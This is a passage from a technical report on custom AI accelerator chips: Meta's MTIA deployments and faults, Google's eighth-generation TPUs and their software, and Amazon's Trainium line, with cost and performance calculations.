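Meta presented the MTIA 100, which Coburn and colleagues call experimental, in May 2023. Rijo treats the abandoned chip as an earlier design, but TechInsights' *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* reports that Meta decided against using the first MTIA widely, so the two accounts may concern the same chip. The MTIA 100 used only 25 watts, and a server held 12 of them. TechInsights interprets Meta's data as showing that the chip did well on small recommendation models but worse than the alternatives on large ones.

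### What the MTIA 200 saved

The MTIA 200 followed in 2024. It has more than three times the MTIA 100's peak arithmetic speed on a chip only about 13% larger, mostly because of a newer manufacturing process and a faster clock. According to Rijo, Meta had it in production in 16 data center regions less than nine months after receiving the first silicon. A server with 24 MTIA 200s performs about as well as one of Meta's servers with eight GPUs, so three of the chips roughly match one GPU.

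Coburn and colleagues report that the chip cut total cost of ownership by an average of 44% compared with GPUs for the models Meta had moved to it, which means about 1.8 times as much output per dollar. To make the comparison, the company wrote software that could serve the same model on either kind of chip. Meta split live traffic between them and compared advertising revenue, response times, error rates and prediction accuracy.

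The paper also reports results separately for nine production models, which got 1.33 to 2.1 times the GPU's performance per dollar and 0.8 to 1.21 times its performance per watt. On average, performance per watt was almost the same on both chips, so electricity explains little of the saving, and most of it must come from cheaper hardware. Coburn and colleagues note that GPU makers have had much longer to optimize power use.

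These are Meta's own measurements, and the paper doesn't name the GPU. Meta kept models that didn't suit the MTIA 200 on GPUs, so the 44% can't be applied to all of its AI work. Still, a test on live traffic is better evidence than peak specifications. Production results were 5% to 90% better than those from replayed traffic, partly because real demand varies and large GPUs spend more time underused.

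The savings took months of work on one advertising model, which is among Meta's five most important recommendation models. The model initially delivered half as much performance per dollar on the MTIA 200 as on GPUs. By its launch eight months later, it delivered 1.8 times as much as on GPUs, even though other engineers had made it almost seven times as demanding during that time.

Much of the improvement came from keeping data in the chip's SRAM. One proposed change to the model would have tripled some of its inputs, moved intermediate results to the slower LPDDR memory and cut throughput by 90%. Meta rejected it and added two small layers instead, which improved the model's predictions by a similar amount and still fit in SRAM.

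Meta also improved scheduling. Each request needed embedding-table lookups and then calculations on the results, but the chip sometimes began the next request's lookups before finishing the first request's calculations. Meta combined two kinds of lookup into one job, which halved the number of lookup jobs. The 99th-percentile response time fell from 99 milliseconds, just under the limit of 100, to 86, so Meta could put more traffic on each chip.

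### Faults found in production

LPDDR memory made the MTIA 200 cheaper but also caused the largest problem. It has no built-in error correction, and when Meta designed the chip, nobody knew how often LPDDR would fail in a large data center. Meta checked 1,700 servers and found memory errors in 24% of them, usually on only one card per server.

The engineers first tried to tolerate the errors. They deliberately flipped bits to see which parts of a model could withstand it, and found that an error in an embedding table or certain bits of a weight could ruin the output. Protecting only those areas was hard to do without losing too much speed, and checking data in software was too slow. Meta therefore turned on error correction in the chip's memory controller for everything, which reduced throughput by 10% to 15%. The 44% saving already includes this loss.

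A second fault appeared in 2024, when Meta made its stress tests harder. About 1% of the test servers lost contact with an MTIA chip under full load, as did about 0.1% of production servers running certain models. The cause was a deadlock, in which parts of a system wait for one another indefinitely. The chip's control processor was waiting for data from the host server, but the data had to queue behind earlier transfers. The on-chip network was holding up those transfers until the control processor finished another task, which the processor couldn't do without the data.

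Meta fixed this by moving the data into the chip's own SRAM. It could do so with a firmware update because it controls the chip's low-level software. In 2024, Meta released 23 firmware updates for the MTIA 200 across its data centers, compared with one or two a year for its GPUs.

After testing about 3,000 chips, Meta raised the clock speed from 1.1 to 1.35 GHz, which increased throughput by 5% to 20%. Six months after deployment, it cut the power reserved for each rack by nearly 40%, because its early estimates were based on models that engineers hadn't yet tuned for the chip and were too high.

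### Olympus and the Samsung project

Meta has had less success with chips for training generative models. Tech Brew (2026) cites a February report by The Information that Meta had scrapped an advanced training chip, code-named Olympus, after several development problems.

Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering, gave a different explanation in September, citing cost as a main reason for canceling Olympus. *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports him as saying that the chip would have handled both training and inference and was due in 2028 or 2029. A chip that did both might cost about 30% more, which he considered unacceptable for data centers using several gigawatts. If such a chip were no faster at inference, Meta would get 23% less output for every dollar it spent on chips.

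The two explanations are compatible, since development problems often raise costs. Song had reason to stress the explanation that reflects better on Meta's engineers. Either way, Meta has no announced chip intended mainly for training large generative models.

According to Korean media reports cited in *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung* (Farooqui, 2026), Meta asked Samsung's chip design division in 2026 to suspend work on another custom chip. The reason is unclear. The suspension doesn't necessarily affect the roadmap Meta announced in March, because Meta designs those chips with Broadcom.

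### Iris, Arke and Astrid

News about the three chips that follow the MTIA 300 has come mainly from a leaked memo and an interview with Song.

On July 9, Reuters reported on an internal Meta memo about a chip code-named Iris (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026, *Meta to put AI chip into production in September*). Testing had taken only six weeks and turned up no major problems. Meta planned to have Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) start manufacturing the chip in September.

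Iris is almost certainly the MTIA 400. Paul and colleagues write that Meta unveiled Iris in March under its technical name, along with three other processors, so it must be one of the four chips on the roadmap. The MTIA 300 was already in production by then, Arke is the MTIA 450, and Astrid is the MTIA 500, which leaves only the MTIA 400. The timing also fits, because Meta said in March that it had finished testing the MTIA 400 in its labs and was preparing to deploy it.

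As of early December, there was no public confirmation that manufacturing had begun on time. Advanced chips take months to manufacture and package, so even if production started in September, few could be in service yet.

Meta received the first 12 samples of Arke from TSMC on September 1, and engineers ran Meta's own models on them the same day. Measured performance was within 2% to 3% of the simulated performance. Song said the tests had revealed no obvious design flaws, but that several months of debugging and optimization remained, while TSMC was still increasing output. Meta expects to start installing the chip in the first half of 2027. In March it had said "early 2027", so the schedule may have slipped slightly, or Meta may be leaving itself more room.

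Astrid was further behind. In mid-September, its design was about a month from completion, and Song expected the chip to be in data centers by the end of 2027. He said Meta would deploy it more widely than Arke. The March target for mass deployment was 2027, so a delay of even a few months would now push deployment into 2028.

Song claimed that Meta's chips run AI models more efficiently than the products Nvidia was shipping in September. In *Meta развернёт собственные ИИ-чипы MTIA 450 в дата-центрах в первой половине 2027*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Darth Sahara (2026) traces the September news to Song's interview with the Los Angeles Times and notes that no independent measurements support the expected energy savings. Song's comparison may also soon be out of date, because Nvidia will have newer chips on the market by the time Arke is in wide use.

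### One gigawatt of Meta's own chips

Data center operators often measure computing capacity by the electrical power it needs. According to the July memo, Meta planned to deploy seven gigawatts of computing infrastructure in 2026 and to double that to 14 gigawatts in 2027. It expected to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. To secure parts, it had signed multiyear agreements with Samsung for memory, Sandisk for flash storage and Sumitomo Electric for fiber-optic equipment.

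MTIA has accounted for little of this capacity so far. In March, Meta said it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, most of them presumably MTIA 200s. At 90 watts each, even 900,000 MTIA 200s would use only 81 megawatts, about 1% of the seven gigawatts planned for 2026. Their servers would add to that, but the total would still be a small share.

The new deployments will use far more power. Song said in September that Meta had committed to deploying more than one gigawatt of its own chips over the following 12 months. A gigawatt could power about 830,000 MTIA 400s or 710,000 MTIA 450s, but fewer once servers, networking and cooling are included. Arke won't arrive until 2027, so Meta probably needs Iris to meet much of this commitment.

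Reuters describes the 14 gigawatts as overall computing power, which would mean that Meta adds about seven gigawatts in 2027. If Meta meets its one-gigawatt commitment, its own chips will account for about a seventh of that. They will be an important part of its new capacity for the first time, but most of that capacity will still use other companies' chips. For comparison, *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a single gigawatt-scale cluster that Meta built for work on its Muse models.

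Song expects deployment to speed up after the first year, provided that demand for AI doesn't collapse.

### Purchases from Nvidia, AMD and Google

Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) reported on the day of the March announcement that Meta would keep buying chips from other companies. Meta had made several very large deals in the weeks before.

On February 17, Nvidia announced a multiyear agreement for Meta to deploy millions of its current Blackwell and newer Rubin GPUs. A week later, AMD announced an agreement to supply Meta with six gigawatts of GPUs over several generations, with shipments for the first gigawatt due to begin in the second half of 2026. Tech Brew lists a $60 billion deal among that month's purchases, a figure widely reported for the AMD agreement. The AMD agreement is several times larger than Meta's commitment to its own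 chips, though it covers a longer period.

AMD may customize some of the chips it sells to Meta. *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4* (Shilov, 2026) describes a report that Meta will use a version of AMD's MI400 series with a third of the usual memory for recommendation systems. Having less memory could make the chip much cheaper, especially since memory prices have risen sharply in 2026, but also less versatile.

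The example language model from the first section shows why. Its weights take up 25 GB, and each user's cache takes up 1.3 GB, so a chip with 144 GB has room for about 90 users, while one with the usual 432 GB would have room for about 310. A recommendation model doesn't need caches for long conversations, and Meta can spread its embedding tables over many chips. If the report is correct, Meta is buying a specialized AMD chip for the kind of work it originally designed its MTIA chips to do.

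Google also supplies Meta with chips, though the two compete in advertising and AI models. Tech Brew reported in March that Meta had signed a multibillion-dollar deal for Google's TPUs. By October 22, the TPUs were running in Meta's own data centers and serving AI models in production, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*).

New software has made it easier for Meta to run its models on Google's TPUs. Meta writes its models in PyTorch, but the inference programs SGLang and vLLM previously depended on JAX, Google's AI framework, to run on TPUs. Google has announced versions of both that work directly with PyTorch, and Meta uses the SGLang version. Most models need little rewriting, so adding another supplier takes Meta less work.

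### Which work goes to which chip

Meta hasn't published a full account of where its models run, but its statements give a rough division.

| Workload | Meta's own chips | Chips Meta buys |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation inference | MTIA 200 | Nvidia and AMD GPUs |
| Recommendation training | MTIA 300 | GPUs |
| Generative AI inference | MTIA 400, 450 and 500, as they arrive | GPUs and Google TPUs |
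| Training large generative models | None designed mainly for this | GPUs |

The division isn't strict, even within one system. Andromeda, which narrows tens of millions of ads down to a few thousand candidates, ran on Nvidia chips and MTIA in 2024. Rijo reports that Meta had extended it to AMD chips by January 2026, and that the extension and changes to the model nearly tripled its computing efficiency. GEM, a larger advertising model, trains on thousands of GPUs. Meta transfers what GEM has learned to hundreds of smaller models that choose ads for users. It hasn't disclosed which chips run each of these models, so the share of ad decisions that depends on MTIA is unknown.

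Meta still buys many of its chips from other companies because it needs generative AI inference now, and the first MTIA chip designed mainly for that won't reach data centers until 2027. It also buys chips for training, because the MTIA 450 and 500 are mainly for inference and Meta canceled its Olympus training chip.

Buying chips also protects Meta if its own are late or poorly suited to future models, which the failed 2022 rollout showed could happen. Even a successful MTIA chip won't handle every kind of inference. Song says Arke and Astrid are general-purpose chips that Meta did not design for services that need extremely fast responses.

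Keeping several suppliers means engineers must adapt software and data centers to each new chip. According to the July memo, adopting the latest GPUs "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time". Meta can reduce this work by writing models that run on more than one kind of chip, as it did when it compared the MTIA 200 with GPUs. It can then run them on whichever suitable chips it has available.

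## Google's TPU 8i and the chips around it

Google designed its first tensor processing unit (TPU) more than a decade ago for its own voice recognition and translation services, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), a post by the company's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes it as a plug-in card for inference. Google optimized the next TPU, which arrived in 2017, for training, and has roughly alternated between the two kinds of chip since. Training and inference have a lot in common, because every training step starts by running the model forward, as inference does. TPUs now both train and serve Gemini, Google's family of large generative models.

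### Ironwood and the "age of inference"

In April 2025, Google introduced Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, as its first for the "age of inference". Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google anticipated several years ago that customers would need more inference as they put advanced models into production. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) call Ironwood the first TPU generation with which Google competes for other companies' inference work, by selling or renting them chips.

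Ironwood is a general-purpose chip. Google Cloud's product page *Tensor Processing Units* lists training, reasoning and inference among Ironwood's uses. A full pod of 9,216 chips performs 42.5 exaflops (42,500 petaflops), or about 4.6 petaflops per chip. According to Ibarra and colleagues, the AI developer Anthropic uses its TPUs mainly for training.

### Why Google split the TPU in two

On April 22, 2026, Google announced two eighth-generation chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. A chip that does both jobs has circuits that sit idle during one of them, and these take up area and part of the power budget. At the Hot Chips conference in August, Google also argued that training needs a lot of arithmetic and many connections between chips, while inference needs more HBM and SRAM for each unit of arithmetic.

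AI agents were another reason. They carry out tasks in many steps, and each step has to wait for the one before, so small delays add up.

The division isn't strict, and Vahdat notes that both chips can run various workloads. Google also recommends the 8i for reinforcement learning, a part of training in which a model generates many answers through inference and the system adjusts the model's weights to favor the better ones.

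The specifications below come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The crossover and speeds are calculated with the formula and example model from the first section, for 100 users with a 1.3 GB cache each.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Large-scale training | Inference, reinforcement learning |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
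| SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| 4-bit arithmetic, FP4 | 12.6 PFLOPS | 10.1 PFLOPS |
| Network | 3D torus, up to 9,600 chips | Boardfly, up to 1,152 chips |
| Crossover at 4 bits | 483 users | 294 users |
| Example model, tokens/s per user | 42 | 55 |

The 8i does a fifth less arithmetic per second than the 8t but reads its memory almost a third faster, and each user in the example also gets tokens almost a third faster. The 8i also has room for about 200 such caches, compared with about 147 on the 8t.

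### SRAM, HBM and 4-bit arithmetic

The 8i has 384 MB of SRAM, three times as much as Ironwood. Google sized it to fit the KV caches of reasoning models in production, and Vahdat says it keeps a model's active working set entirely on the chip. This can only be true if many chips share the work or the caches are small. Llama 3 70B, the Meta model from the first section, needs about a third of a megabyte of cache per token, so 384 MB would hold about 1,200 tokens of a single conversation and nothing else.

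The 1,024 active chips in a full pod have 393 GB of SRAM in total, in principle enough for the example model's weights and about 280 caches of 1.3 GB each. Models that compress their caches need far fewer chips. But an operator who runs a large model on a few dozen chips will still have most of the data in HBM.

The 8i has more memory bandwidth than the 8t because it has eight stacks of HBM instead of six. Each stack on either chip delivers about 1.1 TB/s, which is consistent with HBM3E and well below the 2 TB/s of the newer HBM4.

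Both eighth-generation chips also have native 4-bit arithmetic, meaning that their circuits multiply 4-bit numbers directly. Ironwood can run a model with 4-bit weights, which saves memory, but it has to multiply them in a larger format, so the arithmetic is no faster. Gupta and Mugazambi report that 4-bit numbers double the speed of the 8t's matrix unit, the part of a TPU that does most of the arithmetic.

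They also say that large models remain accurate at 4 bits. But Ibarra and colleagues report some loss of quality compared with 8 bits on Nvidia's GPUs. How much a customer gains from the new circuits will depend on whether its models remain accurate enough at 4 bits.

### The Boardfly network

Earlier TPUs used a 3D torus, a grid in which each chip connects to its neighbors in three dimensions and each row wraps around to form a ring. A message between distant chips passes through the chips in between, and each step is a hop. On a ring, the farthest chip is halfway around, so in a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips the longest trip is

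8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops.

This layout suits training dense models, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors. It suits mixture-of-experts models less well, because the expert a token needs may be on any chip in the pod. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) quotes Vahdat as conceding that Google's usual way of connecting chips supported throughput but not latency.

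Boardfly, the 8i's network, has three levels:

- A tray holds four chips and has 16 connections to the outside.
- Eight trays form a group. Copper cables connect every tray in the group to every other, using 11 of each tray's 16 connections.
- Up to 36 groups form a pod, connected through optical switches.

Each tray has five connections left over for other groups, which gives each group 40, enough for a direct link to each of the other 35 groups. A message to a distant chip can cross most of the pod in one hop, and the longest route is seven hops instead of 16. A full pod contains 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active at once.

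The longest trip matters because an exchange that involves every chip isn't finished until the last message arrives. Suppose each hop takes 200 nanoseconds and a model has 60 layers with two exchanges per layer. Cutting nine hops from every exchange would save about 0.2 milliseconds per token. At 55 tokens a second for each user, a token takes 18 milliseconds, so the saving would be only about 1%. At 1,000 tokens a second, it would be about a fifth. Boardfly is therefore most useful where speed for each user is the priority. Google reports a latency improvement of up to 50% for workloads that communicate heavily.

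The 8i also moves some of the work of AllReduces and similar collectives to the chiplet that handles networking. A circuit there called the Collectives Acceleration Engine adds up the chips' partial results, so the data doesn't have to travel to the compute chiplets or through HBM. Google says the engine reduces the on-chip delay of these operations by up to five times. Meta's message engines on the MTIA 300 work on a similar principle.

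The engine replaces Ironwood's four SparseCores, which handle embedding-table lookups, among other jobs. The 8t keeps its SparseCore. Google thus made the 8i less suitable for recommendation models in order to run language models faster, while Meta kept support for embeddings in its more general MTIA 400.

### Google's claims and their baselines

Google compares the new chips with Ironwood, not with Nvidia's GPUs.

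| Chip | Claimed improvement over Ironwood | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| TPU 8i | Up to 80% more inference per dollar | Mainly large mixture-of-experts models at low latency |
| TPU 8t | Up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar | Large-scale training |
| Both | Up to twice the performance per watt | Not specified |

An 80% gain in performance per dollar would cut the cost of each token by 44%. Vahdat omits "up to" in the announcement and says businesses could serve nearly twice as many customers at the same cost, which is the best case. The 80% figure is for low-latency serving, where Boardfly and the new engine help most, so a service that runs large batches with looser latency limits would probably gain less. Google hasn't named the model or the number format behind the figure.

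The claim that an 8t pod has nearly three times the computing power of its predecessor, Ironwood, compares speeds in different number formats. The 8t pod's 121 exaflops are for 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks, while Ironwood's 42.5 are for 8-bit. The 8t runs half as fast at 8 bits, so a pod should manage about 60 exaflops, or 1.4 times Ironwood's figure. If the 8i also runs half as fast at 8 bits, one chip performs about 5 PFLOPS, barely more than an Ironwood chip's 4.6. Most of the 8i's advantage for an 8-bit model would then have to come from memory, networking and lower costs.

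Independent tests have covered the older Ironwood chip but not yet the 8i. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) found Ironwood competitive with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on performance per dollar.

### The TPU 8i Max and 8tx

On November 9, 2026, Google added two systems that reuse the same silicon. The TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* calculates that the Max would have about 20.2 PFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic, 768 MB of SRAM and 17.2 TB/s of HBM bandwidth. The article suggests that pairing chips may be a way to increase bandwidth without moving to HBM4.

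Google intends the 8i Max for very long context windows. A context window is the amount of text or other data that a model can consider at once. Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, puts a million tokens at roughly 750,000 words. With a million tokens of context, one user's cache for a model like Llama 3 70B would take up about 328 GB, more than all the HBM on an 8i. Dotson reports that the Max doubles both the amount and the speed of the HBM. That would give it 576 GB, enough for the cache and the model's weights.

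The Max has the same total memory and arithmetic as two separate 8i chips, so the balance between the two is the same as in a single 8i. Its advantages are that less data has to leave the package and twice as much silicon fits into the same rack space.

The TPU 8tx is for governments and regulated companies that want to run models on sensitive data. Systems usually encrypt data in storage and in transit but decrypt it for processing, which exposes it to anyone who controls the machine. To address this, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the 8tx combines the 8t's silicon with AMD host processors that keep prompts and model weights encrypted in the host's memory. The system checks a TPU's identity and security settings before letting it read that memory. Hardware then isolates the data while the TPU works on it.

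The 8tx uses an AMD host processor, while the other eighth-generation chips use Google's own Axion. Google hasn't said why it chose AMD, but TechRadar notes that Google's existing confidential computing services run only on AMD and Intel processors. The 8tx also uses Boardfly instead of the 8t's torus, and Google claims up to half the latency of the 8t. It still has a training chip's memory, with a quarter less bandwidth than the 8i, so customers get slower decode in exchange for security. They can also use it for small-scale training.

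In April, Google promised general availability of the 8t and 8i by the end of 2026, but in mid-November Google Cloud still listed both as "coming soon", along with the 8i Max and 8tx. Ironwood was then the newest TPU generally available to cloud customers. *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the 8i Max and 8tx will launch in 2027.

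### From JAX to native PyTorch

For years, Google tuned TPUs mainly for its own framework, JAX, but most outside customers use PyTorch. Running PyTorch on TPUs often took them a lot of extra engineering work, according to a Reuters report cited in TechInformed's *Google moves to make TPUs feel native to PyTorch*.

Ibarra and colleagues use vLLM, the inference program that Meta also runs on MTIA, to illustrate the problem. Its first TPU version used PyTorch/XLA, which collected operations into a graph for XLA, Google's compiler. Its second used TorchAX, a translation layer that intercepted each operation in a PyTorch model and converted it to JAX, which ran it on the TPU.

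Translating PyTorch code to JAX is awkward for inference. PyTorch programs often change data in place, as vLLM does when it adds each new token to the KV cache, but JAX's compiler needs every change to appear as an explicit input and output. The developers therefore had to pass the weights and the cache to JAX in that form, and new vLLM features could require more work to connect the two frameworks.

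*TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Google's replacement in April. TorchTPU makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device, much like a GPU. A developer moves a model to it with a short command, and PyTorch sends each operation directly to the TPU software. The developer can use eager mode to find errors, or graph mode to have XLA compile the model. Meta has also been involved, and its director of PyTorch engineering presented the system with two Google engineers (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026, *TorchTPU*).

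TorchTPU is "native" in the part that developers see, but underneath it still relies on XLA, whereas Meta's MTIA software uses PyTorch's own compiler and Triton. Kernels that need to be very fast are still specific to TPUs, and Google's engineers write many of them in the Pallas language. Gupta and Mugazambi say customers can bring existing PyTorch models to TPUs unchanged. That may be enough to get a model running, but Ibarra and colleagues report that making the first one fast took hundreds of engineering hours.

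One of those improvements shortened a small delay that recurs in every mixture-of-experts layer. At each of these layers, the chips have to send one another a list of the experts each token needs and a list of the weights to give those experts' results. The software used to send the two lists separately. Google's engineers combined them, with no change to the hardware, and saved about 80 microseconds per layer in tests with DeepSeek-V3. The model has 58 such layers, so each pass through it became about 4.6 milliseconds faster.

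TorchTPU was still in private beta in early September, but by mid-November Google Cloud was describing it as open source. According to PyTorch's documentation, TorchTPU will replace PyTorch/XLA.

### From renting TPUs to selling them

Google originally offered TPUs to outsiders only through its cloud, where customers rent time on machines that Google owns and runs. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7* that Google had begun selling the hardware itself to several companies by November 2025. A year later, Google counted nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI developers, trading firms, retailers and universities. Some of these customers now have TPUs in their own data centers.

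Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the most important of them. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Anthropic had committed to more than a million TPUs, about 400,000 bought directly and about 600,000 rented through Google's cloud. SemiAnalysis expects Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by 2029.

Kitson reports that regulatory filings show a further agreement under which Anthropic may buy up to $150 billion of TPUs between 2028 and 2031. That maximum is slightly more than the most Meta expected to spend on all its AI infrastructure in 2026.

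When Google sells its chips, the buyer provides the building, electricity and upkeep, so Google can supply more computing than its own sites have power for. Vahdat calls power a binding constraint on data centers. The buyer also pays Google a margin. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that an Ironwood chip costs Google $1.03 an hour to own and run, and their comparison of internal and external costs implies about $1.21 for a large outside buyer. If those estimates are right, a large buyer pays about 17% more than Google does for the same computing.

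Google and Oracle plan to offer TPUs on Oracle's cloud in 2027, which would be the first time a competing hyperscale cloud has offered them. This makes the 8tx more useful, because the owner of a valuable model may have to run it in a building that someone else controls. Google will also let selected customers install the 8tx in their own data centers. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) argues that both November systems suit private data centers better than the cloud.

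Meta uses its MTIA chips only for its own products, so it has to support only its own engineers. Google also supplies TPUs to other companies, now including Meta, so it has to make them work with models and software it didn't write. This is a large part of the reason for TorchTPU. Having outside customers also lets Google spread the cost of designing a chip over many more units. If it needs fewer chips than it forecast, it can sell or rent the surplus, while Meta would be left with idle chips.

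For now, Google's TPUs are in short supply. According to Kitson, customers have already reserved all of them, so a chip that goes to Anthropic is one that Google can't use for Gemini.

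## Amazon's Trainium chips

Google split its general-purpose TPU into a training chip and an inference chip. Amazon Web Services (AWS) began with separate chips for training and inference, then moved much of its inference to the training chip. In December 2026, it introduced a division between prefill and decode, the two stages of inference.

### From Inferentia to Trainium

AWS first offered its inference chip, Inferentia, to cloud customers in 2019. Amazon (2026) writes in *Inside a decade of Amazon chip design* that every generation of its chips began with a customer workload that needed something better. In 2019, customers wanted to run fairly small models around the clock for jobs such as recognizing speech or images. These models didn't need the large memory and fast networks of a training system, so a simpler chip could run them more cheaply. Trainium followed as a separate line for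 training.

Large language models made the division between Trainium for training and Inferentia for inference less useful. Serving these models takes a lot of HBM, high memory bandwidth and many closely linked chips, all of which Trainium already had because training needs them too. Trainium2 has 96 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 2.9 TB/s, and 64 of the chips form a scale-up domain. The two lines had also become more alike, since Inferentia2 uses the same type of core as the first Trainium.

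Amazon's 2023 announcement of Trainium2, *AWS Graviton4 is the most powerful and energy-efficient AWS processor to date*, already mentioned generative AI applications as well as training. Two years later, AWS chief executive Matt Garman told CRN that Trainium2 served more than half of the tokens on Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models (*AWS Trainium3 AI Is 'The Best Inference Platform In The World'*). Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* noted that AWS had changed its message about the chip, which it had launched for training.

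Trainium succeeded at inference first. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) attributes this to how often models change. An inference service runs the same few models for months, so engineers can tune each one by hand. Trainium's software was too limited for researchers training models, who constantly try new designs and need support for almost anything they write.

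Amazon's overview of its chip business lists three families: Trainium for training and inference, Graviton for general computing, and Nitro for networking, storage and security. It omits Inferentia, which suggests that Trainium has taken over its role. AWS may still run the older Inferentia chips, but it does not seem to have explained publicly what became of them.

AWS justifies using one chip for both inference and training by pointing to reinforcement learning, which mixes the two in a balance that can shift. It argues that customers can move Trainium chips from one task to the other as their needs change, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report on AWS's re:Invent conference.

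### Trainium3

AWS made Trainium3 generally available in December 2025. The figures for single chips below come from AWS's technical documentation.

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 96 GB | 144 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |
| Main SRAM | 224 MB | 256 MB |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 0.67 PFLOPS | 0.67 PFLOPS |
| 8-bit arithmetic, FP8 | 1.3 PFLOPS | 2.5 PFLOPS |
| 4-bit arithmetic, MXFP4 | None | 2.5 PFLOPS |
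| Chips in largest scale-up domain | 64 | 144 |

Trainium3 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as its predecessor, but 16-bit arithmetic is no faster. Using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones reduces the data it has to read but doesn't speed up its arithmetic. The formula from the first section puts the crossover at about 257 users with 8-bit weights and 128 with 4-bit weights. The example language model and about 90 users' caches of 1.3 GB each would fill one chip's HBM, and each user would get about 34 tokens a second.

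AWS sells access to Trainium3 chips in a system called an UltraServer, which links up to 144 of them. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) lists 362 PFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic for a full system, up to 4.4 times as much as a Trainium2 UltraServer. Each chip is about twice as fast, and the system has 2.25 times as many chips. A full UltraServer has 20.7 TB of HBM, the same as Meta's MTIA 400 domain, which has half as many chips with twice as much memory each.

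Switches connect each chip to all the others, which suits mixture-of-experts models. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) reports that on Bedrock, Trainium3 runs up to three times as fast as Trainium2 and generates more than five times as many tokens per megawatt at a similar speed for each user.

### Working in tiles

Trainium's basic unit of work is not a thread, as on a GPU, but a tile, a rectangular block of numbers from a larger matrix. To multiply two matrices, the chip goes through these steps:

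- Data-movement engines copy tiles from HBM into the main SRAM.
- A tensor engine multiplies pairs of tiles and adds up the products in a second, smaller SRAM.
- Other engines apply functions to the results, such as the exponentials in softmax.
- The data-movement engines write the finished tile back to HBM, or leave it in SRAM if the next step needs it.

The engines work on different tiles at the same time, and software has to arrange much of this overlap, as it does on Meta's MTIA chips. Trainium also has general-purpose processors for operations that don't suit the specialized engines. According to ALLPCB, each core in the first Trainium has eight of these processors, which programmers can use directly from C and C++. Sixteen separate cores manage communication between chips.

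Chen and colleagues argue that this design is simpler for AI than Nvidia's, which added circuits for tiles to a chip built around threads. In their tests, Trainium3 reached its full HBM bandwidth even with small transfers, which Nvidia's GPUs could not do. That should help with decode, because inference software often stores KV caches in small blocks scattered across memory. The tests were not entirely independent of Amazon, whose chip engineers helped check them.

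### Neuron and native PyTorch

Neuron is AWS's software for Trainium. Like Google, AWS used to rely on PyTorch/XLA, which required developers to add special commands to their code to mark where one step ended. PyTorch's standard tools for spreading a model over many chips didn't work, and Chen and Patel write that researchers had to relearn how to write a training program.

The replacement, TorchNeuron, supports PyTorch's eager mode, compiler and standard tools for using multiple chips. In principle, a developer only has to change the device name in the code from "cuda" to "neuron". To lead the work, AWS hired the person who had led Google's effort to run PyTorch natively on TPUs.

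Chen and Patel tried the system on Trainium3 for several weeks and liked it, but they found some bugs and judged it far less mature than CUDA. They rated Neuron Explorer, a tool that shows what each part of the chip is doing, well above its Nvidia and AMD equivalents. AWS uses up to 80,000 processor cores for automated testing, which should help the company find faults before customers do.

Experts who want more speed can write kernels in NKI, the Neuron Kernel Interface. Engineers at Anthropic have tuned kernels this way to use about 90% of the tensor engine's capacity on Trainium3. SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* reports that expert kernel writers prefer to control a chip's eight cores individually or in pairs, while most researchers would rather treat them as one device. AWS supported individual and paired control first and planned to add the single-device option by mid-2026. It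 also planned to open-source most of its software so that outside developers could improve it.

### A request on Trainium3SR

On December 1, 2026, AWS announced Trainium3SR, which adds a new SRAM-based chip to Trainium3. Trainium3 handles prefill, and the new chip handles decode.

AWS demonstrated the system with Ergo, an open-weight Amazon model for coding and other agent work. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes Ergo as a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters that uses 55 billion of them for each token. Ergo's number format on these chips isn't public, so the calculations below assume 4 bits per parameter.

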